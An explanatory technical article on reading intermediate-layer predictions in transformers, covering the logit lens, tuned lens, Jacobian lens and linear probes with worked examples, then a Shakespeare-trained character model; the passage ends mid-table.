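# Intermediate-layer predictions in small transformers during overfitting and inference

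## How a prediction can be read at each layer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, reads a text and computes a probability for every item that might come next. Its layers adjust an internal state in turn, and a last step converts the final state into the prediction. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, pointed out in *interpreting GPT* that applying this last step to the state after any layer gives a provisional prediction. This method is called the logit lens. Researchers have since used it, along with several refinements that have learned parameters, to follow predictions through the layers of both trained models and models still in training.

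### From text to probabilities

A fixed procedure first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. The set of possible tokens is the vocabulary. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while the small model in Shyam Pather's *Beyond Self-Attention* has 65, all of them characters. Models also differ in how they split the same word. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026).

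The model converts each token into an embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2). The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running state that the model keeps for each token position. Each layer, or block, has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Each part computes a vector and adds it to the residual stream, so at any point the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

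The value of the stream at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Write $h_l$ for the hidden state after $l$ layers, with $h_0$ for the embedding. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

where $F_l$ stands for whatever the next layer computes. $F_l$ can be very complicated (through attention it also depends on the states at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out). The addition is what matters for reading the layers, because it makes the final state equal to any earlier state plus all the later updates.

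After the last layer the model normalises the state. The usual operation, LayerNorm, shifts and rescales the numbers so that they have a standard average and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. Next comes the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one vector per vocabulary item. The model multiplies the state with each of these vectors, entry by entry, and adds up the products. That gives one score per token, the logit. Finally the softmax function turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

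$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials are all positive, and dividing each by their total makes the results sum to one. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Pather's model, trained on Shakespeare's plays, gives "a" a probability of 0.819 after the characters "my most gr", with "e" next at 0.081. The token with the highest probability, here "a", is the top-1 prediction. The model makes such a prediction at every position in the text. To generate more than one token, it appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

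### The logit lens

Since the final state is $h_l$ plus the later updates, the model's logits are LayerNorm($h_l$ + later updates) $W_U$. Belrose and colleagues get the logit lens from this expression by setting the later updates to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

The result is the prediction the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. The lens has no parameters of its own, because both the normalisation and the unembedding come from the model. After the last layer, no updates are left to drop, so the lens and the real output must agree exactly. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026), a browser tool for the logit lens, uses this agreement as a test that every exported model has to pass.

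A readout is any method that turns a hidden state into a prediction, and an intermediate prediction is one read from a layer before the last. A report of a prediction should always name the readout, because two readouts can give different tokens for the same state. For example, the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues applies a learned map to the state before turning it into a prediction.

### An example with three words

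This example uses a model with two layers, hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words: *cat*, *dog* and *the*. Their unembedding vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). It omits normalisation because, with only two numbers per state, LayerNorm's rescaling would turn every unequal pair into (1, −1) or (−1, 1), removing most of the differences between states.

Say the embedding is (0.2, 0.1). The logit for cat is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.2, the logit for dog is 0.1, and the logit for "the" is −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. The exponentials are 1.221, 1.105 and 0.741, which sum to 3.067, so cat gets 1.221 / 3.067 = 0.40. The first layer then adds (0.3, 1.2) and the second adds (2.0, −0.3). Repeating the arithmetic after each gives:

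| Point in the model | Hidden state | Logits: cat, dog, the | Probabilities: cat, dog, the | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | cat |
| After layer 1 | (0.5, 1.3) | 0.5, 1.3, −1.8 | 0.30, 0.67, 0.03 | dog |
| After layer 2 | (2.5, 1.0) | 2.5, 1.0, −3.5 | 0.82, 0.18, 0.002 | cat |

At the first layer where "cat" is the top prediction, its probability is only 0.04 higher than that of "dog", which suggests almost no preference between them. The top-1 column alone leaves out this margin, so the correct answer seems to appear, disappear and return.

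Without normalisation the unembedding is linear, so it can be applied to the updates as well as to the states. Layer 2's update of (2.0, −0.3) raises the logit of cat by 2.0, and lowers that of dog by 0.3 and that of "the" by 1.7. The update therefore switches the prediction from dog back to cat mostly by raising cat's logit. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this layer-by-layer accounting direct logit attribution.

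### Depth and training time

The table follows one run of a finished model, from the bottom of the stack to the top. Running a model with its weights fixed is called inference, so the weights (the numbers inside the $F_l$, the embedding and $W_U$) are the same in every row. Training sets the weights over thousands of small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step, and one can apply the logit lens to each checkpoint just as to the finished model. An answer can therefore "gradually emerge" over depth or over training steps, for quite different reasons.

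Pythia, a family of openly released models, is convenient for this because each of its 16 models has 154 checkpoints. Okada and colleagues gave the six-layer, 70-million-parameter Pythia the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". At training step 8,000, the logit lens's top-1 predictions after layers 3, 4, 5 and 6 are "the", "the", "Japan" and "Tokyo". At step 143,000, the end of training, they are "business", "capital", "Tokyo" and "Tokyo", so the right answer now appears one layer earlier. Even then, "Tokyo" has a probability of only 0.082, which is enough to rank first among some 50,000 tokens. Each list shows how the prediction changes with depth, and comparing them shows how it changes during training. Two numbers summarize these changes. Prediction depth is the number of layers after which the top-1 prediction stops changing, and iteration learned is the training step after which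 the model's own top-1 prediction stays fixed.

### Two losses, overfitting and memorisation

The training program measures the model's error at each position as −ln $p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model's final output gave to the token that came next. The average over the training text is the training loss. If the right word in the three-word example is cat, the loss at that position is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. The program then changes all the weights slightly to lower the training loss. The held-out loss (or validation loss) is the same average over text not used for training.

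Overfitting is fitting the training examples in ways that do not help, or that harm, predictions on unseen data. Sebastian Raschka's teaching notebook, *Pretraining on Unlabeled Data*, gives a clear example by training a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers and about 124 million parameters) from scratch on one short story of 5,145 tokens. The program made ten passes over 4,608 of these tokens and held out another 512.

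| Training step | Pass through the story | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.781 | 9.933 |
| 15 | 2 | 5.961 | 6.616 |
| 35 | 4 | 4.069 | 6.226 |
| 55 | 7 | 2.104 | 6.134 |
| 85 | 10 | 0.391 | 6.452 |

A loss of 0.391 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 1.5 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 6.452 to choosing among more than 600. Whitney (2025), in the university course *CS 696 Applied Large Language Models*, reran the same script and ended at 0.358 and 6.542, so the pattern does not depend on a single run.

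The chapter summary from Manning, the book's publisher, dates the start of overfitting to the second pass, where the held-out loss flattens. That loss still fell slightly until the seventh pass, though, and only then began to rise. Either date is defensible, because most of the improvement on the training text between steps 15 and 55 did not carry over to unseen text, and training after step 55 made predictions on unseen text worse. The choice matters when studying an overfitted model, because standard practice may discard that model. For example, *train_shakespeare_char.py*, the settings file for a well-known six-layer Shakespeare model, is set to save a checkpoint only when the held-out loss improves, because overfitting is expected.

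By the end, Raschka's model was reciting passages of the story word for word. Recitation is the usual test for memorisation in language models. In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Arnold (2025) gives the model the first part of a training text and checks whether it continues with the exact remainder. But a model might get some of the remainder right just by knowing English. A stricter definition suits the small-model experiments better, in which memorisation means reproducing a training answer that no general rule learned by the model would give. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) create such answers by putting false sums such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 among correct ones. The true sum is 5485, so the model cannot get 7143 by adding correctly.

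Memorisation often occurs together with overfitting, but it concerns particular examples rather than average losses. Arnold describes overfitting as sufficient but not necessary for memorisation, since large models also reproduce training text when their held-out loss is good.

### What an intermediate prediction could mean

The loss depends only on the final output. In the three-word example, the state after layer 1 gives cat a probability of 0.30. That prediction would have a loss of 1.20, but it isn't included in the training loss. Training does change layer 1's weights, but only through their effect on the last layer's output. Why, then, should the intermediate states make sense as predictions at all, and what do we learn about the computation when they do?

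Intermediate predictions need not make sense. Suppose layer 1 had left the state at (−1.3, 0.5), which is the earlier state (0.5, 1.3) rotated by a quarter turn. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers the original. If layer 2 then added (3.8, 0.5), the final state would still be (2.5, 1.0), "cat" would still have a probability of 0.82, and the loss would be the same. But the logit lens after layer 1 would now give "the" a probability of 0.54 and "dog" 0.40. Since the loss is identical, training does not directly favour either version. nostalgebraist made this point in general form and offered two reasons why GPT-2's states might still stay in readable coordinates. Each layer adds to the state, so it can easily leave most of it unchanged, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few drastic ones. These tendencies are plausible, but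 they don't guarantee readable states, and the logit lens does fail on some models.

Even a sensible reading leaves open whether the model uses the information the readout finds. In the original version of the example, layer 2 might add (2.0, −0.3) whatever state it receives. The "dog" after layer 1 would then correctly show what stopping early would produce, but layer 2 would not use it. Alternatively, layer 2 might add (2.0, −0.3) only because "dog" was in the lead. The table would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing the state and observing the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues do this by pairing the logit lens with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. They treat the lens as showing what information a state contains, and patching as showing what the model uses. They also note the converse problem,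 that later layers may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

Small models suit this work because researchers can choose the training data, keep every checkpoint and sometimes know in advance which intermediate results a correct computation needs. The smallest are the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues, which have one or two layers and no feed-forward parts. Elhage and colleagues also consider a model with no layers, which applies the unembedding straight to the embedding. It can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Purpose-built models are larger. Those of Du and colleagues have four or eight layers and 256 numbers per hidden state, and Pather's has six layers and about 10 million parameters. The smallest GPT-2 and the 160-million-parameter Pythia are at the upper end of the range. By comparison, GPT-3 already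 had 96 layers in 2020.

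## Reading GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia: the logit lens and its successors

### GPT-2 in 2020

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per hidden state and 1,558 million parameters. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to this model as it processed the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The earliest layers' predictions were sometimes nonsense and sometimes roughly the right kind of word, such as one with the right part of speech. Later layers improved on these. After "GPT-3, an", the early predictions included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million", although the model's final prediction was a comma and the true next word was "billion".

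Top-1 predictions leave out near misses, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the token that the model finally chose. By the middle layers that token was usually near the top of the list, even where another token still led. A third measure, the KL divergence, compares whole distributions. If $p$ is the final output and $q$ an intermediate prediction, it is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

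It is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree, and large when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. In the three-word example it is 0.65 bits for the embedding, 0.83 after layer 1, where "dog" is the most probable word, and 0 after layer 2. In GPT-2 it dropped abruptly at the first layer and then fell smoothly towards zero.

From this drop nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input tokens almost at once. Readers objected that KL divergence is not a distance. It changes when $p$ and $q$ swap places, and a state can move much closer to the output without moving equally far from the input. nostalgebraist then compared each layer with the input token as well. That comparison also showed a jump at the first layer, but a far smaller one, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257. "Discards" was therefore too strong. (GPT-2 suits this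 comparison because it uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the lens applied to the embedding returns roughly the input token. A model with two separate matrices need not start there.)

nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word first only in the very last layers, even though the model could have copied it from the earlier phrase. So the model had kept the word in some form that the lens did not rank highly at that position. At the first "plasma", the word kept an unusually high rank through the layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" were poorly preserved when they first appeared in the GPT-3 abstract.

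A comment under the post points to a paper on BERT, an older Google language model, that had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

### Why an untrained readout can work

Besides nostalgebraist's two reasons for expecting readable states (additive layers and the penalty on large weights), the equations for training suggest another.

Training follows the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's internal numbers. Since the final state $h_L$ is $h_l$ plus the later updates, the chain rule gives

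$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial h_l}=\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial h_L}\left(I+\frac{\partial\,(\text{later updates})}{\partial h_l}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. It comes from the skip connection, which carries the old state past each layer so that the layer's update can be added to it. Because of this term, every layer receives the output's gradient directly, as well as a version that has passed back through the layers above.

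The direct part has a simple meaning. If we leave out normalisation and write $u_i$ for the unembedding vector of token $i$, the loss at the final state falls fastest in the direction

$$u_{\text{right}}-\sum_i p_i u_i$$

This direction points towards the right token's vector and away from the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. In the three-word example, where "cat" is the right answer, it is (0.19, −0.18). Both layers receive the same vector, so training pushes both to write more of "cat" and less of "dog" in the coordinates that the unembedding uses.

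This argument from the equations isn't conclusive. The indirect part of the gradient can outweigh the direct part, for instance when a later layer needs information that has no useful meaning as a next word. The example with a rotated hidden state also has exactly the same loss, so the argument is only a reason to think training is less likely to end up there.

Belrose and colleagues do find some support for this, though, using an argument adapted from earlier work on image classifiers. To a first approximation, the final loss equals the loss from applying the final classifier at layer $l$, plus a term for each later update. That term is negative when the update points against the gradient of the loss at its own layer. They measured these directions in Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, on about 16 million tokens, and found that the update at every layer pointed against the gradient at least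 95% of the time.

The alignment was weak, however. The cosine between update and gradient, which would be −1 if they pointed in exactly opposite directions, never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. That is far more than chance would give in so many dimensions (the 5th percentile for random vectors was −0.0006), but over 99% of each update's squared length still pointed in other directions. The steady push towards the right token is therefore a small part of what each layer writes. In the same model, skipping any single layer except the first barely raised the loss, which fits a picture of many small adjustments.

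The first layer's importance also fits an explanation that a reader of the 2020 post gave for the abrupt jump at that layer. An embedding can only support a guess based on one token. The first layer brings in the preceding text through attention, so the largest improvement should come there.

nostalgebraist considered another possibility, that "plasma" might survive as "the kind of word that comes after plasma". But the layers don't share weights, so each would have to learn this translation separately. The early guesses would also have to look like naive continuations of one word, and many were oddities such as "Garland". In the comments, nostalgebraist suggested that middle layers might reuse the directions of tokens that are implausible in context as working space and subtract them again before the end. That would account for the oddities, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

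### Where the logit lens fails

The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, the first model it was tried on, but in 2021 nostalgebraist found that it got little useful information from GPT-Neo, a family of openly released models from the research group EleutherAI. Including the model's last layer in the readout helped somewhat, but even then Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

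The lens fails in a more misleading way on two other models. Belrose and colleagues found that, for more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top-1 prediction is often just the current token. This is probably because the state still contains a strong trace of that token, which the unembedding turns into a high score, rather than because the model expects every word to be repeated.

Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias. They averaged the probability that the lens gives each vocabulary item over a large body of text, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two sets of averages. An unbiased lens would score zero, even if its individual predictions were uncertain. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the score was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so for a typical token in the model's output, the lens's average probability is too low by a factor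 of roughly 16 to 32. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure, despite the models' very different sizes.

Such a bias undermines the natural reading of intermediate predictions as a belief updated on new evidence. If the lens always assigns too little probability to "the" at layer 10, we can predict before seeing any text that the probability of "the" will rise in later layers. Some of the apparent updating then comes from the lens's bias shrinking across layers.

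One cause of the distortion is that the coordinates drift between layers. Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of the hidden state vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, and found that the pattern grew less similar the further apart two layers were. The pattern at the final layer often differs sharply even from the layers just before it. The unembedding fits that final pattern, so applying it to an earlier layer can give a misleading reading of the hidden state there.

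Another cause is a few outlier dimensions, entries that vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from then on. If 767 of the 768 numbers in a state have a size of about 1 and the last has a size of 100, LayerNorm divides everything by a spread of about 3.7 instead of 1. This shrinks every contribution from the ordinary entries by that factor, although those entries have not changed. An outlier that is present in the middle of the model and absent at the end, or the reverse, will therefore distort the lens.

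### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct the logit lens in two steps. The logit lens sets all later updates to zero. But if the later layers add, say, a large positive amount to some entry on every text, zero is a poor stand-in. So the first step replaces zero with a learned constant vector $b_l$, one for each layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l+b_l)$$

A constant can't undo a rotation or rescale an outlier. The second step therefore multiplies the state by a learned matrix $A_l$, which translates from the coordinates of layer $l$ to those of the final layer:

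$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l)=\text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l+b_l)$$

A matrix plus a constant is an affine map. The model's own normalisation and unembedding still follow it, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout. The training program adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's prediction:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(\text{final output}\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l)\big)\right]$$

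Each map starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens is the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens, which took under an hour on eight GPUs. Reusing the unembedding greatly reduces the number of parameters to train. For the smallest GPT-2, $A_l$ has about 590,000 entries, while a new unembedding would have 38.6 million per layer.

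The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the text better across GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia. Its results were also more consistent between independently trained models. A map trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with a modest loss, which suggests that the drift is gradual. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found the same problem in a transformer with layers designed to be more interpretable. Mid-network updates were illegible with the raw unembedding, and a tuned lens showed the computation behind a prediction several layers earlier.

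### What the lens could learn for itself

Any trained readout may compute part of the prediction itself. If the map for layer 3 were trained on the true next token in the text, it could find patterns in the hidden state that the model never uses, because a hidden state contains far more than the model's current prediction. The readout at layer 3 might then be more accurate than the model's final output, and its predictions would tell us about the map rather than the model.

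Training the lens on the model's output doesn't reward it for learning anything beyond what the model has learned, because the loss is lowest when the lens reproduces the model's final distribution exactly, including its mistakes. If the model wrongly gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a lens that decodes "Canberra" from the hidden state gets a higher loss than one that outputs "Sydney".

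Training does push the tuned lens to learn what the *remaining layers* do. In the three-word example, suppose that layer 2 adds (2.0, −0.3) to every state it receives. The best constant for layer 1 is then $b_1$ = (2.0, −0.3), and the tuned lens after layer 1 gives "cat" a probability of 0.82, while the logit lens gives "dog" a probability of 0.67. "Dog" is what the model would output if it stopped after layer 1, and "cat" is the best forecast of its final output. The tuned lens is therefore better for finding when the answer becomes predictable, but it can hide an intermediate step.

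A linear probe has no protection of this kind. It is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict a chosen label, such as a word's part of speech. It doesn't use the model's unembedding or output, so the label doesn't have to be a token the model would ever produce. But the probe can learn to do the task itself. Suppose a state stores two digits separately, and we train a probe to say whether their sum is greater than 9. The probe will succeed even if the model never added them, because a linear classifier can add two stored numbers and compare the result with a threshold.

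Probes also recover much information that is irrelevant to the model's answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images of simple coloured objects to three vision-language models of about 7 to 11 billion parameters and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object was present. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered the number and colours of the other objects, which the question had not mentioned, with near-perfect accuracy. They stress that a probe measures whether information is available in a state and doesn't establish that the model uses it.

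### Does the model use what the tuned lens uses?

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions in the hidden state that most influence the tuned lens also influence the model's output. They erased a direction by replacing the state's component along it with that component's average over the data, and measured the direction's influence as the KL divergence between the lens's predictions before and after the erasure. After finding the most influential direction, they searched for the next one at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased each direction from the model's own hidden states, let the remaining layers run, and measured the change in the final output.

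At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that had more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). No direction had a strong effect on the lens and a weak one on the model, so there was no sign that the lens relied on information the model does not use.

In a second test, on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens's prediction and the model's final output change in the same way. At each layer, they replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from a different text, then compared the resulting shifts in the prediction and the output. The shifts agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

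I read these results as good evidence against the worst case, in which the lens relies on spurious features, but as weaker evidence about any particular word in a lens display. The correlation concerns averages over many texts, and some correlation is expected because the lens is trained to match the same output that the test measures. The model was also more sensitive than the lens, since even the directions that mattered least to the lens had some effect on the output. Most importantly, erasing a direction shows that later layers depend on something in it, but not that they treat "dog" as a provisional answer and revise it.

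### The smallest GPT-2, layer by layer

The choice of lens changes the results even for GPT-2, where the logit lens works best. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The first two columns of figures give the share of positions where the top-1 prediction was the true next token. The last column gives the share where the tuned lens was right for the first time.

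| State | Logit lens | Tuned lens | First correct here (tuned lens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| After layer 2 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
| After layer 3 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| After layer 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| After layer 5 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| After layer 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 4.0% |
| After layer 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 3.4% |
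| After layer 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 5.9% |
| After layer 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.0% |
| After layer 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.9% |
| After layer 11 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 3.7% |
| After layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 3.0% |

The tuned lens is right more often after layer 1 (9.0%) than the logit lens is after layer 6 (8.6%). Estimates of the layer by which the model can predict the answer can therefore shift by five layers depending only on the lens. The overall pattern depends less on the choice of lens. With either one, accuracy rises slowly over the first five layers and fastest between layers 8 and 10, where the tuned lens gains about 5 percentage points per layer.

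Individual tokens vary widely around this average. In Balogh's examples, "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first layer, while "second", as the unit in the speed of light, becomes the top prediction only at the last layer.

The last column adds up to 47%, so the tuned lens ranked the right token first at some point for 47% of positions. The final output was right for only 39%, so later layers replaced a correct intermediate prediction in at least 8% of positions. Thirteen guesses at each position will sometimes include a lucky one, so this doesn't mean that the later layers do harm. But because correct predictions can be lost, the first layer with the right answer is a poor measure of when the model has settled. Prediction depth avoids this problem because it ignores answers that later layers replace. Belrose and colleagues found that prediction depth correlates with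 how late in training a model learns an example.

Balogh's figures come from one model and one kind of text, and other models or texts could give a different curve.

### The Jacobian lens

A newer readout corrects for changing coordinates without training a map. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it as the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which number $i$ of the final state changes when we nudge number $j$ of an earlier state. For each layer, the lens uses the average of this matrix:

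$$J_l=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_l)=\text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(J_l h_l)\,W_U\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the nudge, $t'$ is the same or any later position, and Norm is the model's final normalisation. The average runs over $t$, $t'$ and many prompts. It includes later positions so that the readout reflects how a state can affect words the model produces much further on. The top-ranked tokens are those that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later, across contexts.

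Setting $J_l=I$ gives the logit lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also expresses a single token's score as the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed direction for that token and layer, divided by a scale that is the same for all tokens. The ranking of tokens therefore depends only on their dot products.

The three-word example shows how the three lenses differ. In one version, layer 2 adds (2.0, −0.3) to its input. In the other, layer 1 outputs a state rotated by a quarter turn, and layer 2 reverses the rotation and adds the same vector. The added vector is constant, so its derivative is zero and the Jacobian includes only the reverse rotation.

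| After layer 1 | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | dog, 0.67 | cat, 0.82 | dog, 0.67 |
| Rotated version | the, 0.54 | cat, 0.82 | dog, 0.67 |

The Jacobian lens corrects the rotation, as the tuned lens does, but leaves out what layer 2 would add on every text. The separation is never this clean in a real model, which has many layers that respond to the state in complicated ways. Still, the example matches what Gurnee and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large model from Anthropic. On prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output. They found it less useful for this purpose than the Jacobian lens or the logit lens, which was useful but less reliable in earlier layers.

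The Jacobian lens needs little data. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but in their tests as few as 10 prompts were enough for it to beat both older lenses. Most of the computation goes into the derivatives, which take one backward pass through the model for each number in the final state.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens as correlational and their own as causal. The mathematics makes this contrast less sharp than it sounds. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the average Jacobian with an ordinary least-squares fit, meaning the matrix $W^*$ that best predicts the final states from the earlier ones when combined with a constant. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the two are equal:

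$$\mathbb{E}[J]=\text{Cov}(y,h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}=W^*$$

where $y$ is the average of the final states from the current position onwards. So under that assumption, averaging derivatives and fitting a line to observed states give the same matrix. The practical difference from the tuned lens must then come from elsewhere: from states that are not Gaussian, from the tuned lens's constant, or from its KL loss. The later positions seem a less likely source, since Gurnee and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they left those out.

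The same analysis helps explain where the Jacobian lens fails. Real states are not Gaussian, and no single matrix can reproduce nonlinear layers. Yan and colleagues measured the error from each source in Qwen3-8B and found that both are largest in the early layers and shrink towards the output. Readings from roughly the first third of a model are noisy, and those from the last few layers mostly show the next token. *U-Space* (2026) therefore takes its readings two-thirds of the way through the model, for instance at layer 40 of 60.

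In between, the gain over the logit lens can be large. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, for the capital of the state containing a given city. At the city's token, the state was among the Jacobian lens's top five words from a median of layer 7, compared with layer 22 for the logit lens. But because the Jacobian lens averages over contexts, it reads names well from early layers but does worse on words with many meanings. At layer 4, it ranked ordinary words in antonym and translation prompts only about 200th at their own positions, and words with more dictionary senses ranked lower. It can also show only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Zahedi and colleagues also confirmed, by editing hidden states, that a word can be readable at a position without the model using it there.

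Most of this evidence comes from models much larger than GPT-2. There are published Jacobian lenses for GPT-2, but Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have the same kind of readable intermediate content.

| Readout | What it needs | Question it answers | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's own final normalisation and unembedding; no training | What would the model output if the remaining layers added nothing? | Misreads states in other coordinates; favours some tokens on every text; can echo the input |
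| Tuned lens | A learned matrix and constant for each layer, trained on text to match the model's output | What final output does this state allow us to forecast? | Can skip intermediate steps by learning what later layers usually do |
| Jacobian lens | Derivatives of the final states, averaged over up to about 1,000 short prompts | Which tokens does this state tend to make the model say, now or later? | Noisy in early layers; weak on words with many meanings; limited to single tokens |
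| Linear probe | Hidden states with labels that the researcher chooses | Can a linear classifier recover this label from the state? | Can learn the task itself; finds information that the model may never use |

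## A character-level model trained on Shakespeare

*Beyond Self-Attention* describes each layer through the training text, whereas the readouts so far describe a hidden state through the vocabulary or through labels that a researcher chooses. Its author, Shyam Pather, followed a tutorial by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to train a six-layer model with 10.8 million parameters on a 1,115,394-character file of Shakespeare's plays. He then spent six months investigating how the model turns a prompt into a prediction.

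Pather claims that each layer has learned to match a prompt to a class of strings in the training text. The layer's prediction is approximately the proportion of times each character followed those strings. The model's output is a weighted sum of the six layers' predictions.

### Looking up similar strings

The procedure uses the vector that each layer's feed-forward network adds to the residual stream:

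1. Run a ten-character prompt through the model and keep the feed-forward vector from each layer.
2. Do the same for all 858,923 different ten-character strings in the text.
3. For each layer, select the strings whose vectors have a high cosine similarity to the prompt's (1 would mean identical directions).
4. Count the characters that follow the selected strings in the text.
5. Multiply each layer's counts by a fixed weight, add them up and divide by the total.

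For the prompt "And only l", 94 strings have a similarity of at least 0.95 in the first layer. They include "l gladly l", "hen they l" and "ur Henry l", and every one of them ends in "y l". The characters that follow them give almost the same distribution as the full model:

| Next character | After the 94 strings | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| i | 0.389 | 0.437 |
| o | 0.250 | 0.204 |
| a | 0.222 | 0.195 |
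| e | 0.139 | 0.160 |
| u | 0 | 0.004 |

Pather measures the difference with the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Unlike KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and stays finite when one probability is zero, which is common when probabilities come from counts. Here the distance is 0.07. For comparison, a 50/50 split between two characters is 0.11 from a 65/35 split and 0.17 from a 73/27 split. The square roots make the distance sensitive to small probabilities, so the largest term in the sum comes from "u", even though "u" has the smallest gap in the table.

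The good match depends on the threshold of 0.95, which Pather chose by trying different values and keeping the one that worked best. At 0.90, 612 strings qualify, "o" replaces "i" in first place, and the distance grows to 0.29. At 0.97, only 33 strings qualify and the distance is 0.15.

### Combining six layers

The first layer alone often fails. For "hing tremb" the model gives "l" a probability of 0.999, as in "tremble", but the 57 strings that match in the first layer favour "e", and the distance is 0.63. With all six layers it falls to 0.02. These are the settings Pather used for every prompt, with the number of matches for "And only l":

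| Layer | Similarity threshold | Matching strings | Weight |
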